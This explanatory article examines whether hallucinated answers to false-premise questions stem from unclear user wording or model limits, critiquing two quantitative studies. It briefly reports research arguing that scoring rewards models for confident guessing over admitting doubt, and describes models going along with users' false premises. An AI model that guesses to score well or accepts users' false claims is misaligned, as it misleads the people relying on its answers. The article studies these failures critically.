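# False-premise questions and hallucinated answers: is the cause the user's ambiguity or the model's limits?

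## Unclear questions, false premises and kinds of error

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models answer many questions correctly, but they also give false or made-up answers in the same confident tone, which researchers call hallucinations. False-premise questions, which assume something untrue, often lead to such answers. If a user asks what work won Albert Einstein the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, a model may describe his work on the photoelectric effect without correcting the year, although Einstein won the 1921 prize.

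Advice to users tends to attribute hallucinated answers to unclear questions. Researchers more often say that the model lacks a fact, fails to use one it has, or was trained in a way that favours guessing. These explanations are hard to compare as long as "a bad question" can mean either a question whose meaning nobody could determine or one that contains a mistake.

### What a question takes for granted

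Linguists use "presupposition" for what a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains that many ordinary words carry presuppositions. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. Presuppositions remain when a speaker turns a statement into a question. "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still implies that somebody stole some tarts, though it doesn't imply, as the statement would, that the knave broke the law.

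Listeners who meet a new presupposition often adjust their beliefs to fit it, which linguists call accommodation. If a colleague says that she has to collect her sister from the station, nobody stops her to ask whether she has a sister. This habit saves time but works badly when the presupposition is false. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence with a false presupposition is itself false. Bertrand Russell counted "The King of France is bald" as false, while Peter Strawson held that it could lack a truth value. For questions, S. Jerrold Kaplan proposed in 1978 that the adequate reply is to deny the presupposition, and *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) adopts this proposal. On this view, a false-premise question has a right answer, and a model that goes along with the premise gets it wrong.

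A question can also be unclear, because it is ambiguous or underspecified. An ambiguous question has two or more readings with different right answers. An underspecified question leaves out information needed to fix one answer, as "Where was he born?" does when nobody has said who "he" is. The two overlap, since missing information can leave a question with several readings. One can often list all the readings of an ambiguous question, but no such list exists for "Where was he born?". *AmbigQA* (2020), a dataset of real Google searches, pairs ambiguous questions with rewrites that each have a single reading. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which draws on that dataset, counts 2,460 rewrites for 575 ambiguous questions, a little over four per question.

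### One question in four versions

A question can be unclear, rest on a false premise, or both. The four versions below differ only in whether they specify what the asker wants and in the year of the prize.

| | True premise | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | How many Swedish kronor did Albert Einstein's 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics bring at the time? | How many Swedish kronor did Albert Einstein's 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics bring at the time? |
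| **Unclear** | How much was Albert Einstein's 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics worth? | How much was Albert Einstein's 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics worth? |

The right answer to the clear question about 1921 is a figure. The unclear question about 1921 could mean the sum paid at the time or its value in today's money, so a good reply gives both figures, labelled, or asks which one the user wants. A good reply to either question about 1920 corrects the premise, because Einstein's prize was for 1921. The 1920 prize went to Charles Edouard Guillaume for his discovery of anomalies in nickel steel alloys, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences page *Charles Edouard Guillaume*. A model that responds to the unclear 1920 question only by asking "then, or in today's money?" addresses the ambiguity but doesn't correct the false premise.

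The unclear part of these questions has to be outside the premise. If "his" replaces "Albert Einstein's", the 1920 question has a true reading, because "he" could be Guillaume. If the question names Einstein but says only "his 1920 prize", it could refer to the Barnard Medal, which he did receive in 1920. Making the words of a false premise ambiguous can therefore stop it from being false, in which case the experimenter has changed both the clarity of the question and the truth of its premise. The question must also name the year the prize was for, not the year Einstein got it, because he received the 1921 prize in 1922.

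A false premise is thus a feature of the input, since it is in the user's words and the user could remove it, but it is not an ambiguity. The clear 1920 question has only one reading, and it contains a false assumption. Nobody can judge a premise false without first settling what it means. Making the question more precise does not correct the false premise.

Counts from real searches also suggest that the two defects are separate. Yu and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, carry a false presupposition. For NQ-Open, which is drawn from the same collection, *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?* (2024) reports that annotators perceived around 50% of the questions as ambiguous. That figure is uncertain, because 879 of the 1,000 questions the same study sampled from AmbigQA had a single answer. But even the remaining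 12% is more than twice the estimated rate of false presuppositions.

### How often real questions carry a false premise

On some forums the rate is much higher. Yu and colleagues took questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. Of the 8,466 questions they labelled, 2,202 (26.0%) contained a false presupposition. The share was 25.0% in the portion they reserved for testing models, and later work repeats the figure as "a quarter". One user, for instance, asked how power plants store current, but power plants do not store it.

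The annotators read each question alongside the comment that had received the most votes from other users, and did not check it against an encyclopedia. They discarded questions that were subjective, uninformative or too dependent on personal experience. For the rest, they judged whether the comment pointed out a false presupposition and, if it did, wrote down the presupposition and a correction. Two people labelled each question independently. Where they disagreed, additional annotators decided by majority, though the paper reports one additional annotator in its main text and two or three in its appendix.

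This method treats the top comment as the truth, so a question was labelled sound if the comment missed its false presupposition. When Yu and colleagues had people do the task by searching the web instead of reading the comment, their score fell from 85.1 to 70.9 on a 100-point scale that weights both labels equally. A third of the mistakes the researchers examined came from ambiguity, either in the language or about whether the asker had made the assumption at all. The figure of a quarter is therefore an estimate for highly voted questions on one forum, and borderline cases make it uncertain. An earlier study of the same forum found 10%, because it excluded questions whose premise the answer rejected only in part. Yu and colleagues suspect that the rate in Natural Questions is low because that collection was heavily filtered.

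Most of these false premises are less blatant than a wrong year. In a sample of 50, the largest group (30%) had a false predicate, like the stored current. Another 22% assumed a false property. For example, one question asked how martial artists punch through cement blocks without breaking a hand, but the blocks are in fact rather weak. Another 22% assumed a false connection between facts, often a causal one. Experiments that swap one date for another test an easier case.

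### The two claims about the cause

Guidance for users often blames hallucinations on unclear questions. A typical example is the software company SUSE's *Preventing AI Hallucinations with Effective User Prompts*, which puts "Ambiguous prompts" first in its list of the most common causes. SUSE's reason is that vague queries can lead to random or inaccurate answers, but it does not define "vague" or offer measurements to support the order of the list. The other causes listed are missing context, long answers and the lack of a system that looks things up in outside sources. The last two do not concern the wording of a question.

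Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because of how developers train and score them, with scoring that rewards guessing over admitting doubt. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The question was not ambiguous and had no false premise, so a model can hallucinate without either defect. This single example does not show how often each defect contributes to hallucinations.

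Their mathematical argument concerns the early stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) also calls it well established that models fabricate more about a concept the rarer it is in their training text. This accounts well for the birthday but less well for Einstein's prize, which any large body of text must mention many times. On scoring, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but argues that most encourage guessing.

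Some authors list causes of both sorts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) groups them by whether they lie in the data, the model or the prompt. One entry under the prompt is an "overly confirmatory tendency", which sounds more like a trait of a model than a fault in a question. Cossio also summarises a proof that every computable model must hallucinate on some input, whatever the prompting. The proof constructs, step by step, a set of right answers that contradicts the model's outputs. It shows that errors must exist, but not whether a better question would have prevented a particular error.

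### What "main driver" can mean

Either claim becomes testable if the "main driver" of an error is taken to mean a factor whose change alone would make the error vanish. Epidemiologists have long reasoned about causes of disease this way. *Educational note*, a short guide to their concepts of causation, includes MacMahon and Pugh's definition of a cause as something that, had it been different, would have made the effect different. For a large set of errors, the main driver would be the factor whose change alone removes most of them.

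For a wrong answer to the unclear 1920 question, there are four changes to try.

| Change, with the rest held fixed | Applied to the example | If the error disappears | If the error remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | Ask for kronor at the time; keep 1920 | The error needed the unclear wording | Unclear wording was not needed |
| True premise | Replace 1920 with 1921 | The error needed the false premise | Something else in the question or the model suffices |
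| Added knowledge | State who won in 1920 and in 1921 | The model lacked the fact, or needed a reminder of it | Supplying the fact is not enough; the model fails to apply it |
| Different model | Put the same question to another model | The error needed a limit of the original model | Both models share the limit, or the question defeats both |

None of these tests fully isolates the effect of wording. Clearer wording often adds information, as when replacing "he" with "Albert Einstein" tells the model who is meant. Comparing unclear questions with different, clear ones is even weaker, because the questions may also differ in difficulty. *Knowing but Not Showing* finds that models generally do better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones, but only comparing each ambiguous question with its own rewrites comes close to changing the wording alone.

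Using a true premise has a subtler drawback. A model that accepts whatever a question assumes will answer correctly when the date in the question is 1921, but it still has the same weakness. Added knowledge can act as a hint to check the date even when the model already had the fact. A better answer from a different model shows that the fault lies in the original model, but not whether its size, training text or later training was responsible, because the two models usually differ in all three.

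More than one of the four changes may succeed. Suppose a model answers the clear 1920 question wrongly but gets the 1921 question right, and a stronger model corrects the false premise in the 1920 question. Then the false premise and the original model's weakness were both necessary for the error. When an outcome needs several factors together, removing any one of them prevents it. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives the example of cholera, which contaminated water is not sufficient to cause because other factors have to be present too.

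This is why shares of blame need not add up to 100%. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 90 disappear when the premises are made true, and 60 disappear when a stronger model gets the original questions. The shares add up to 150%, so at least 50 of the errors must belong to both groups. It would be wrong to say that the questions caused 90% of the errors and the model therefore caused 10%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar mistake in medicine, where writers have taken the estimate that major risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer and inferred that the other 75% has no known cause, as if each case could have only one cause.

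### Kinds of error

An error is input-induced if changing the question removes it without any change to the model. It is capability-induced if it persists under every wording of the question and only changing the model removes it. By these definitions, the supposed Einstein error is input-induced because replacing 1920 with 1921 removes it, even though a stronger model would have avoided it. Calling it input-induced does not show that the question was unclear or that the model was not at fault. Capability-induced errors are harder to establish because nobody can try every possible wording.

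Errors can also be divided by whether the model has the relevant fact. In an error of ignorance, the model lacks it. In an error despite knowledge, the model answers wrongly even though it gives the fact correctly when asked directly. To separate the two, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, put each question to a model six times in a neutral form, once taking the most probable answer and five times with some randomness. They counted the fact as missing if the right answer never appeared and as known if it appeared every time. For known facts, they then changed the surrounding text to see whether the model would still answer correctly. They set aside questions with mixed results, since knowledge in a model is a matter of degree.

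The two kinds of error call for different remedies. A model that lacks a fact should consult an outside source or abstain, either by declining to answer or by asking the user to clarify. A model that has the fact may need only a different prompt or a change to its internal computation. We can't tell which remedy applies from the wrong answer alone, because a model with no record of Einstein's prize and a model that gives the correct year when asked can both accept 1920. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses this example for models that answer "1921" when asked directly but accept "1920" in a false-premise question. This error is input-induced, because the model gives the right year when asked directly. It is also a limit of the model, which had the fact and did not use it to correct the user.

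## A 2025 study that tried to divide the blame between prompts and models

In *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, published in Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence, Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025) tried to measure how much the user's prompt and the model each contribute to hallucinations. Their main figures have since appeared in advice to users. For example, Tuszynski's blog post *38% of AI Answers Are Wrong* repeats their hallucination rates of 38.3% for vague prompts and 18.1% for structured ones. He concludes that the gap comes from how people write prompts, not from which model they pick.

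The experiment can't support that conclusion. At least one of its "vague" prompts contains a false claim, and its two scores for dividing the blame miss any failure that all the models share.

### Five models, five kinds of prompt

The researchers tested five downloadable models: the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B Instruct, DeepSeek 67B, OpenChat-3.5 and a community model they call Gwen. They report results on three published test sets. TruthfulQA has questions meant to draw out common misconceptions, HallucinationEval covers several subjects, and QAFactEval checks whether an output agrees with a source text. Each model received 100 examples from each set, under five types of prompt and with three random seeds. The hallucination rate is the percentage of outputs with a factual or logical error.

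The paper illustrates the prompt types with one question about Switzerland.

| Prompt type | What the model receives | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The bare question | "What is the capital of Switzerland?" |
| Few-shot | Two or three solved examples, then the question | The capitals of Germany and Italy come first |
| Instruction | A description of the task | The model is a helpful assistant and should answer concisely and correctly |
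| Chain-of-thought | A request to reason step by step | From Zurich to its country, then to the capital |
| Vague or misleading | Deliberately unclear wording | "Can you tell me more about the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva?" |

The 38.3% is the average rate for the "vague or misleading" type, and the 18.1% is the average for chain-of-thought prompts.

### What "vague" covers

The Geneva prompt unambiguously makes a false claim, that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland. The user states this as a belief and doesn't presuppose it, but the right response is still to correct it, as with a false premise. The only open-ended part is "tell me more". Deleting the prompt's last five words would remove the falsehood and leave the request just as open-ended.

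Elsewhere in the paper, Anh-Hoang and colleagues give "Tell me about the Swiss capital" as an example of a vague prompt, and this one makes no false claim. They don't report separate rates for prompts with and without a false claim, so nobody can tell how much of the 38.3% comes from open-ended wording and how much from models going along with something untrue. Answer length may also play a part, because a request to hear about a city invites several sentences, any of which could contain an error, while the other four prompt types ask only for the city's name.

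The low figure is also questionable because the chain-of-thought illustration, as printed, ends with the words "The capital is Bern". If those words were in the prompt, the prompt gave the model the answer. They may instead be the model's output, but the paper doesn't label them as output, although it does label the output in its few-shot illustration. So part of the 20-point gap may come from comparing prompts that suggest a wrong answer with prompts that supply the right one.

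Unlike SUSE, Anh-Hoang and colleagues do define "vague". A prompt earns one point for each of six items:

1. It gives the model a role, such as fact-checker.
2. It specifies the task and the format of the output.
3. It gives units or numeric ranges.
4. It sets a date or version.
5. It states which sources the model may use.
6. It forbids speculation or explains what to do when the answer is unknown.

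The researchers call prompts with two points or fewer "vague" and those with five or six "specific". They exclude prompts that score in between from the comparison.

The checklist measures how detailed a prompt is, not whether its meaning is clear. "What is the capital of Switzerland?" has one reading and one right answer, yet it scores zero. All five example prompts in the table above score two points or fewer, so by this definition they are all vague, including the chain-of-thought prompt. The paper doesn't report hallucination rates by checklist score.

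A false premise doesn't lower a prompt's score. For example, a user could ask how many kronor Einstein's 1920 Nobel Prize was worth. They could also tell the model that it is a fact-checker, ask for a whole number in 1920 kronor, set a cutoff date for its knowledge, rule out outside sources and tell it to write "UNKNOWN" if unsure. That prompt would score six out of six even though Einstein didn't win the 1920 prize.

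The sixth item also changes more than the prompt's clarity, because it encourages the model to abstain. A model that often writes "UNKNOWN" will make fewer false statements even if it understands the question no better. Interpreting its error rate requires knowing its coverage (the share of questions it answers), which the paper doesn't report.

### The two scores

To divide the blame, Anh-Hoang and colleagues define two scores. Prompt Sensitivity measures how much one model's hallucination rate moves from one prompt type to another:

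Prompt Sensitivity = (|h₁ − h̄| + |h₂ − h̄| + … + |hₙ − h̄|) / n

Here h₁ to hₙ are the model's hallucination rates under n types of prompt, and h̄ is their average. If a model hallucinates 20% of the time under four types and 40% under the fifth, its average is 24%. Four of the rates are 4 percentage points from that average and the fifth is 16 points from it. These distances average 6.4 points, so the score is 0.064.

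Model Variability uses the same arithmetic the other way round. It holds the prompt fixed and compares models:

Model Variability = (|g₁ − ḡ| + |g₂ − ḡ| + … + |gₘ − ḡ|) / m

Here g₁ to gₘ are the rates of m models under one prompt, and ḡ is their average.

The researchers took high Prompt Sensitivity as a sign that ambiguous prompts cause the hallucinations, and high Model Variability as a sign of limits inside the model. They counted a score as high if it was above the median of the five models, which was 0.079 for Prompt Sensitivity and 0.057 for Model Variability. They called a model "prompt-dominant" if only its Prompt Sensitivity was high, "model-dominant" if only its Model Variability was high, "mixed-origin" if both were high, and "unclassified", which the paper describes as noise, if both were low.

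| Model | Hallucination rate | Prompt Sensitivity | Model Variability | Label in the paper | Position relative to the medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 31.3% | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant | Above, below |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed-origin | Below, below |
| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2% | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant | Below, above |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4% | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed-origin | Above, above |
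| Gwen | 26.7% | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed-origin | Exactly on both |

Mistral is below both medians, so under the paper's own rule it is "unclassified", not "mixed-origin". Gwen's values are the medians, and the rule doesn't cover a model that falls exactly on them.

The paper also doesn't explain how the Model Variability column was calculated. The formula compares all the models under one prompt, so it gives one number per prompt, but the paper lists one number per model. Each number is most likely the model's average distance from the others. If so, a model can score high by doing better than the rest, because the formula ignores the sign of each difference. DeepSeek has the lowest hallucination rate of the five models, yet Anh-Hoang and colleagues take its Model Variability, the highest of the five, as evidence of gaps in its knowledge.

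### A failure that every model shares

Both scores measure differences, so neither reflects an error rate that is high everywhere. Suppose five models receive the clear question about Einstein's 1920 prize in five wordings, all of which keep the false year, and every model accepts the premise 80% of the time under every wording. Each model's rate always equals its own average, so Prompt Sensitivity is zero. Every model's rate also equals the average across models for each wording, so Model Variability is zero too. Both scores fall below the paper's cutoffs, so the method would classify an 80% failure rate as noise.

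Anh-Hoang and colleagues' table of categories classifies a hallucination that occurs under every prompt and in every model as noise, but their text supports two other diagnoses. They write that a hallucination which persists under every prompt probably comes from the model when explaining how they vary prompts, and that hallucinations consistent across models suggest a fault in the prompt when explaining how they compare models.

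Small changes to the set-up alter how errors are classified. If a better model that never accepts the premise replaces one of the five, the rates under each wording become 80% for the other four models and 0% for the new one. Model Variability rises to 0.256, and Prompt Sensitivity stays at zero for every model. The other four models' errors are now classified as "model-dominant", though those models have not changed.

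Suppose instead that the original five models stay, but one of the five wordings gives the correct year, 1921, and every model answers that wording correctly. Prompt Sensitivity becomes 0.256 and Model Variability returns to zero, which makes the errors "prompt-dominant". Under the paper's interpretation, ambiguous prompts would be the cause, although none of the wordings was ambiguous.

The underlying errors are the same in all three versions, and either a true premise or a better model would remove them. The scores measure only the effect of whichever factor the researchers varied.

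The real results show the same dependence. The overall rates of the best and worst of the five downloadable models differ by 8 points, much less than the 20 points between prompt types. But the paper Tuszynski used as his source also reports rates for GPT-4, a stronger model from OpenAI, that are 17 to 20 points below LLaMA 2's, depending on the test set. With GPT-4 in the comparison, the choice of model matters about as much as the choice of prompt, which undercuts Tuszynski's conclusion.

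### Cutoffs that always find a split

Anh-Hoang and colleagues chose medians to avoid arbitrary thresholds. But with five different scores, two models always come out above the median and two below, however small the differences between them. If every Prompt Sensitivity in the table were a hundredth of its size, so that wording made practically no difference, LLaMA 2 would still be "prompt-dominant".

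A model's label also depends on which other models are in the study. Removing LLaMA 2, with the other scores unchanged, would lower the median Prompt Sensitivity to 0.0785 and raise the median Model Variability to 0.0595. Gwen would then change from "mixed-origin" to "prompt-dominant". The labels can depend on tiny differences. Mistral's Prompt Sensitivity is only 0.001 below the median, while the paper appears to report a standard deviation of 0.007 for that score.

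Chance also inflates the scores. The models' outputs were generated with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a hallucination in one run and not in the next. Because the formula averages absolute differences, random differences can't cancel out, and even a model unaffected by wording would score above zero. Estimating this effect requires knowing how much hallucination rates vary when the same prompt is rerun, but the paper's standard deviations combine variation across random seeds with variation across prompt types.

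### How the paper labels particular errors

The paper's examples of individual errors are also hard to reconcile with its method. LLaMA 2 generated the claim that Marie Curie invented penicillin under a zero-shot prompt, but its output was correct under a chain-of-thought prompt. Anh-Hoang and colleagues attribute this error to the ambiguity of the prompt. They attribute a similar error to the model: DeepSeek generated the claim that Pluto is the largest planet under an instruction prompt, but got Pluto right under a few-shot prompt. In both cases a different prompt removed the error, which under their protocol points to the prompt as the cause.

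Another example is a false-premise question: "If you swallow chewing gum, how long does it take to digest?" It wrongly presupposes that the body digests gum. LLaMA 2 often answered that gum stays in the stomach for seven years, while DeepSeek answered that it passes through within a few days. The paper calls LLaMA 2's error prompt-induced, but also says the model relied on statistical patterns instead of facts, which is a weakness of the model. The question is clearly worded, and DeepSeek avoided the error with the same wording. Removing the false presupposition might also have prevented the error, but the study didn't test a question without it.

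### Contradictions in the results

The abstract lists GPT-4 among the models tested, and a table gives its hallucination rates on the three test sets as 14.3%, 9.8% and 4.7%. But according to the limitations section, the researchers did not evaluate GPT-4. The GPT-4 comparison above can therefore show how much the choice of models matters to the method, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4.

LLaMA 2's hallucination rates also differ between tables. In one table, its rate is lowest on TruthfulQA (27.8%) and highest on HallucinationEval (34.6%). In another, its rate is highest on TruthfulQA (31.2%), and its rate on HallucinationEval is 27.6%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

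The most serious conflict concerns the main finding. According to the caption to a chart of all five prompt types, the type of prompt only weakly affects hallucination rates, which contradicts a fall from 38.3% to 18.1%. The text attributes the weak effect to the prompts having the same meaning, but the one about Geneva has a different meaning. The published article also still contains advice to its writers, including the remark that "a reviewer will clearly see how your paper goes beyond" earlier surveys. These problems don't prove the measurements wrong, but without the individual answers readers can't tell which of the conflicting numbers to trust.

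### Flat averages, changing answers

Even with flawless data, scores based on average rates would hide important variation in the answers to individual questions. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, studied what they call prompt multiplicity, in which different formats of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

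One of the sets, Med-HALT, contains medical questions. Ganesh and colleagues put each question to the models in 20 versions that differed only in the order of the answer options. The chat version of Llama 2 13B was right 34.84% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points between versions, but its answer changed at least once for 60.54% of the questions. The researchers call this share "ambiguity", though it describes the model's answers, not whether a question has two readings. They took the option that the model rated most probable, so random sampling of words can't explain the changes.

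Accuracy stays flat because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model is asked five questions, each in the same five wordings, and answers each question correctly under only one wording, a different one for each question. Every wording then gives one right answer and four wrong ones, a hallucination rate of 80%, so Prompt Sensitivity is zero even though each error could be corrected by rewording the question. Prompt Sensitivity would also be zero if the model failed on the same four questions under every wording, in which case rewording would correct nothing. Model Variability has the same problem. It is zero for two models that get opposite halves of the questions right, even though swapping models would correct every error.

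However, better wording won't necessarily fix an answer that changes with the order of the options, because reordering adds no information and clears up no ambiguity. A model that is guessing will sometimes pick the right option, and over 20 attempts its answer will probably change at least once. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculate how often two randomly chosen formats yield the same answer. If the probability is below 80%, they classify the answer as random even when it is right under the usual format. An error can usefully be called input-induced only if a change in the question reliably removes it.

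The share of answers that changed varied by model and test. Llama 3 8B Instruct had 34.55% accuracy on Med-HALT, about the same as Llama 2 13B Chat, but only 31.03% of its answers changed. On TruthfulQA, 21.79% of Llama 2 13B Chat's answers changed, and most of the models' errors persisted across formats. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the test's focus on widespread myths. Part of the difference between the tests may come from the method, because on TruthfulQA they shuffled six solved examples placed before the question and left the answer options unchanged.

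One TruthfulQA item asks who won the 2032 U.S. presidential election, which has not taken place. Llama 3 8B Instruct alternated between "I have no comment", which the test counts as correct, and naming Donald Trump. The question's false premise and clear wording stayed the same, and only the order of the unrelated examples changed. Ganesh and colleagues also noticed that TruthfulQA answers tended to vary when a question needed clarification or had an unusual correct answer. This somewhat supports the view that unclear questions make errors more likely, but the observation comes from reading examples, not counting them. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, and people seldom ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not apply to current systems in ordinary use.

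### What the 2025 study still offers

If the reported rates are roughly right, they are evidence against putting all the blame on users. Even with chain-of-thought prompts, which did best on average, 18.1% of outputs contained an error. Anh-Hoang and colleagues also observed that when a model lacked the relevant knowledge, asking it to reason step by step sometimes produced a longer answer that was still wrong. They give no count, but one would expect this pattern when errors come from missing knowledge, because asking for reasoning can't supply the missing fact.

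The design is also worth keeping, because putting the same questions to several models under several kinds of prompt lets researchers look for errors that need a particular combination of model and prompt. Anh-Hoang and colleagues describe a statistical model with separate terms for the model, the prompt and their interaction, though they report no estimates from it. This statistical model would capture the 80% failure rate in the toy case, because it estimates the level of error as well as the differences, but it still couldn't divide the blame. If the rate is 80% for every model under every prompt, the data fit equally well whether the whole effect is attributed to the models or to the prompts, and only the researchers' prior assumptions would decide between them.

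To sort the errors by what removes them, researchers need to record each answer and change one thing in the prompt at a time, such as whether a detail is missing, whether a claim is true, or how firmly the user asserts it.

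## Which wordings go with errors in 369,837 benchmark questions

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, checked which features of wording were common in the questions that models got wrong, without changing any of the questions. Their study covered 369,837 questions, which makes it the largest body of evidence that the user's wording matters. Errors were far more common on questions that lacked specific detail, but only slightly more common on questions with a presupposition. The result for presuppositions is almost no evidence about false premises, because most presuppositions are true.

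### From questions to risk labels

Watson and colleagues at J.P. Morgan tested only one model, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their 13 datasets consist largely of trivia, exam questions and questions written for research, although they call the questions "real-world queries". Some questions came with a passage containing the answer, some with a list of options, and some with neither.

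GPT-4o first labelled each question for 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a negation or a rare word, using a definition and five worked examples for each feature. The model was then told to paraphrase each question six times without adding or dropping any facts or constraints. It answered the paraphrases instead of the original question, because it might have memorised the original's answer. Any detail missing from the original should also be missing from all six paraphrases, and any false premise should still be there, so the paraphrases can't show whether clarifying or correcting a question would help.

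A language model judged each answer against the dataset's answer key. Its verdict made up 60% of the answer's score, and two measures of word and spelling overlap made up the rest. Since the cutoff was 0.5, the verdict always decided the outcome. Watson and colleagues labelled a question "safe" if none of the six answers was wrong, "borderline" if one to three were wrong, and "risky" if four or more were. About 31% of the questions were risky.

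"Hallucination" in this study therefore means disagreement with an answer key. The judge marked each answer correct or incorrect and had no category for abstention, so a reply asking the user to clarify would probably count as an error, even where it was the best reply.

### What an odds ratio of 2.38 means

To relate the features to the labels, the researchers used ordinal logistic regression, a statistical method for outcomes that have an order, such as safe, borderline and risky. It estimates how the odds of a worse label change when a feature is present and the other features stay the same. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

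log(odds of a label worse than k) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − τₖ

Here k is "safe" or "borderline", each x is a feature, each β is that feature's estimated weight, and τₖ is a constant for the cutoff. Yes-or-no features are 1 if present and 0 if absent. A feature's odds ratio is e raised to the power of its β. Lack of specificity has a β of 0.868, so its odds ratio is 2.38.

An odds ratio of 2.38 means about 2.38 times as many errors only when errors are rare. If 25% of specific questions are risky, their odds are 25 to 75, or 0.33. Multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of 0.79, or a probability of 44%. If only 5% are risky, the same odds ratio raises the share from 5% to 11%.

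| Feature | When the labelling model should mark it | Share of questions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | A time, place, subject or scope is missing, or several readings are plausible | 18% | 2.38 |
| Clause complexity | The question has several subordinate clauses | 16% | 1.76 |
| Negation | It contains a word such as "not" or "without" | 4% | 1.36 |
| Anaphora | A word such as "he" refers to something outside the question | 22% | 1.24 |
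| Presupposition | It takes some fact for granted | 87% | 1.06 |
| Answerability | It has a verifiable answer in the supplied text or in widely known facts | 93% | 0.33 |

Answerability has the strongest association. Its odds ratio of 0.33 means questions without a verifiable answer have about three times the odds of a worse label. But whether a fact is widely known has little to do with how the user words the question. The labelling model marked "Beyoncé would take a break from music in which year?" as unanswerable, on the grounds that the event might have no definitive answer. GPT-4o both labelled and answered the questions, so its lack of knowledge could have affected both the label and the answer.

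### Adjusting for other differences

These odds ratios are not adjusted for a question's dataset or for whether it came with a passage. This matters because only 8% of questions with a passage were risky, compared with 23% of multiple-choice questions and 44.5% of open questions.

The results for length show how such differences can mislead. Across all questions, longer ones had a lower risk (odds ratio 0.81), but among open questions alone, the risk rose steeply with length. A likely reason is that length included any supplied passage, so the longest inputs often contained the answer.

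In an appendix, Watson and colleagues adjusted for these differences. For each feature, they estimated how likely a question was to have it, given its other features, its dataset and its format. They then compared questions with and without the feature in two ways. The first method gives more weight to questions whose label for that feature is unusual for their type. The second compares questions within ten groups of questions with a similar likelihood of having the feature. Lack of specificity raised the probability of a risky label by 21 percentage points under the first method and 20 under the second. The increases were 10 and 8 points for clause complexity, and 1.6 and 0.7 points for presupposition.

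Mixing easy and hard datasets therefore does not fully explain the association with lack of specificity. The association also kept its direction when the researchers left out one dataset at a time. But they adjusted only for what they measured, which did not include how hard each question was.

### Why 1.06 does not clear false premises

The presupposition label covers both true and false assumptions, so its odds ratio doesn't show that false premises are nearly harmless. Under its instructions, the labelling model had to mark any question that assumes a fact without giving evidence for it, including facts that "may be false or unverifiable". For example, it marked a question asking which country Panama seceded from in 1903, and Panama did secede from Colombia that year.

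Most of the others are probably true as well, since the questions come with answer keys and the label applies to 87% of them. Mixing a few false premises with many true ones can hide a large effect. In a hypothetical example, a model fails on 30% of questions with no presupposition, 30% of those with a true one and 80% of those with a false one. If one presupposition in 40 is false, the model fails on 31.25% of all questions with a presupposition. The odds ratio is then 1.06, as in the study, although it would be 9.3 for false premises alone. The study's odds ratio is therefore equally compatible with false premises having a very harmful effect and with their having no effect.

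The label is also inconsistent. The instructions list "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?" as having no relevant presupposition, though the question presupposes that somebody wrote the book. The 13% of questions without the label are therefore not a clean comparison group.

### Harder questions and narrow answer keys

Lack of specificity is closer to what people mean by an unclear question, but at least two things besides confusion about the meaning could explain its association with errors. One is that unspecific questions may be harder. Watson and colleagues give "What division is the Canadian Army Doctrine of?" as an example of an unspecific question and "Winchester was the capital of which Anglo Saxon kingdom?" as an example of a specific one. The second question is clearer, but its answer, Wessex, probably also appears in far more texts. A model could do better on it for either reason. Difficulty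 would then be a confounder, a third factor that accompanies both the supposed cause and the outcome. Comparing each clear question with a copy that lacks one detail would remove this problem.

The other explanation is that an answer key may accept only one reading of a question that has several. A model that correctly answers another reading then counts as hallucinating, so the missing detail does explain the "error", but the model has not necessarily said anything false.

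Watson and colleagues say their study is mainly observational and their adjusted comparisons provide "at best, quasi-causal evidence". They warn readers not to treat the correlations as evidence of causes, and note that they tested only English questions and one class of model. They are less cautious when they conclude that a substantial part of the risk comes from how far a question commits the model to one reading, and when they advise users to add a time, a place or a name.

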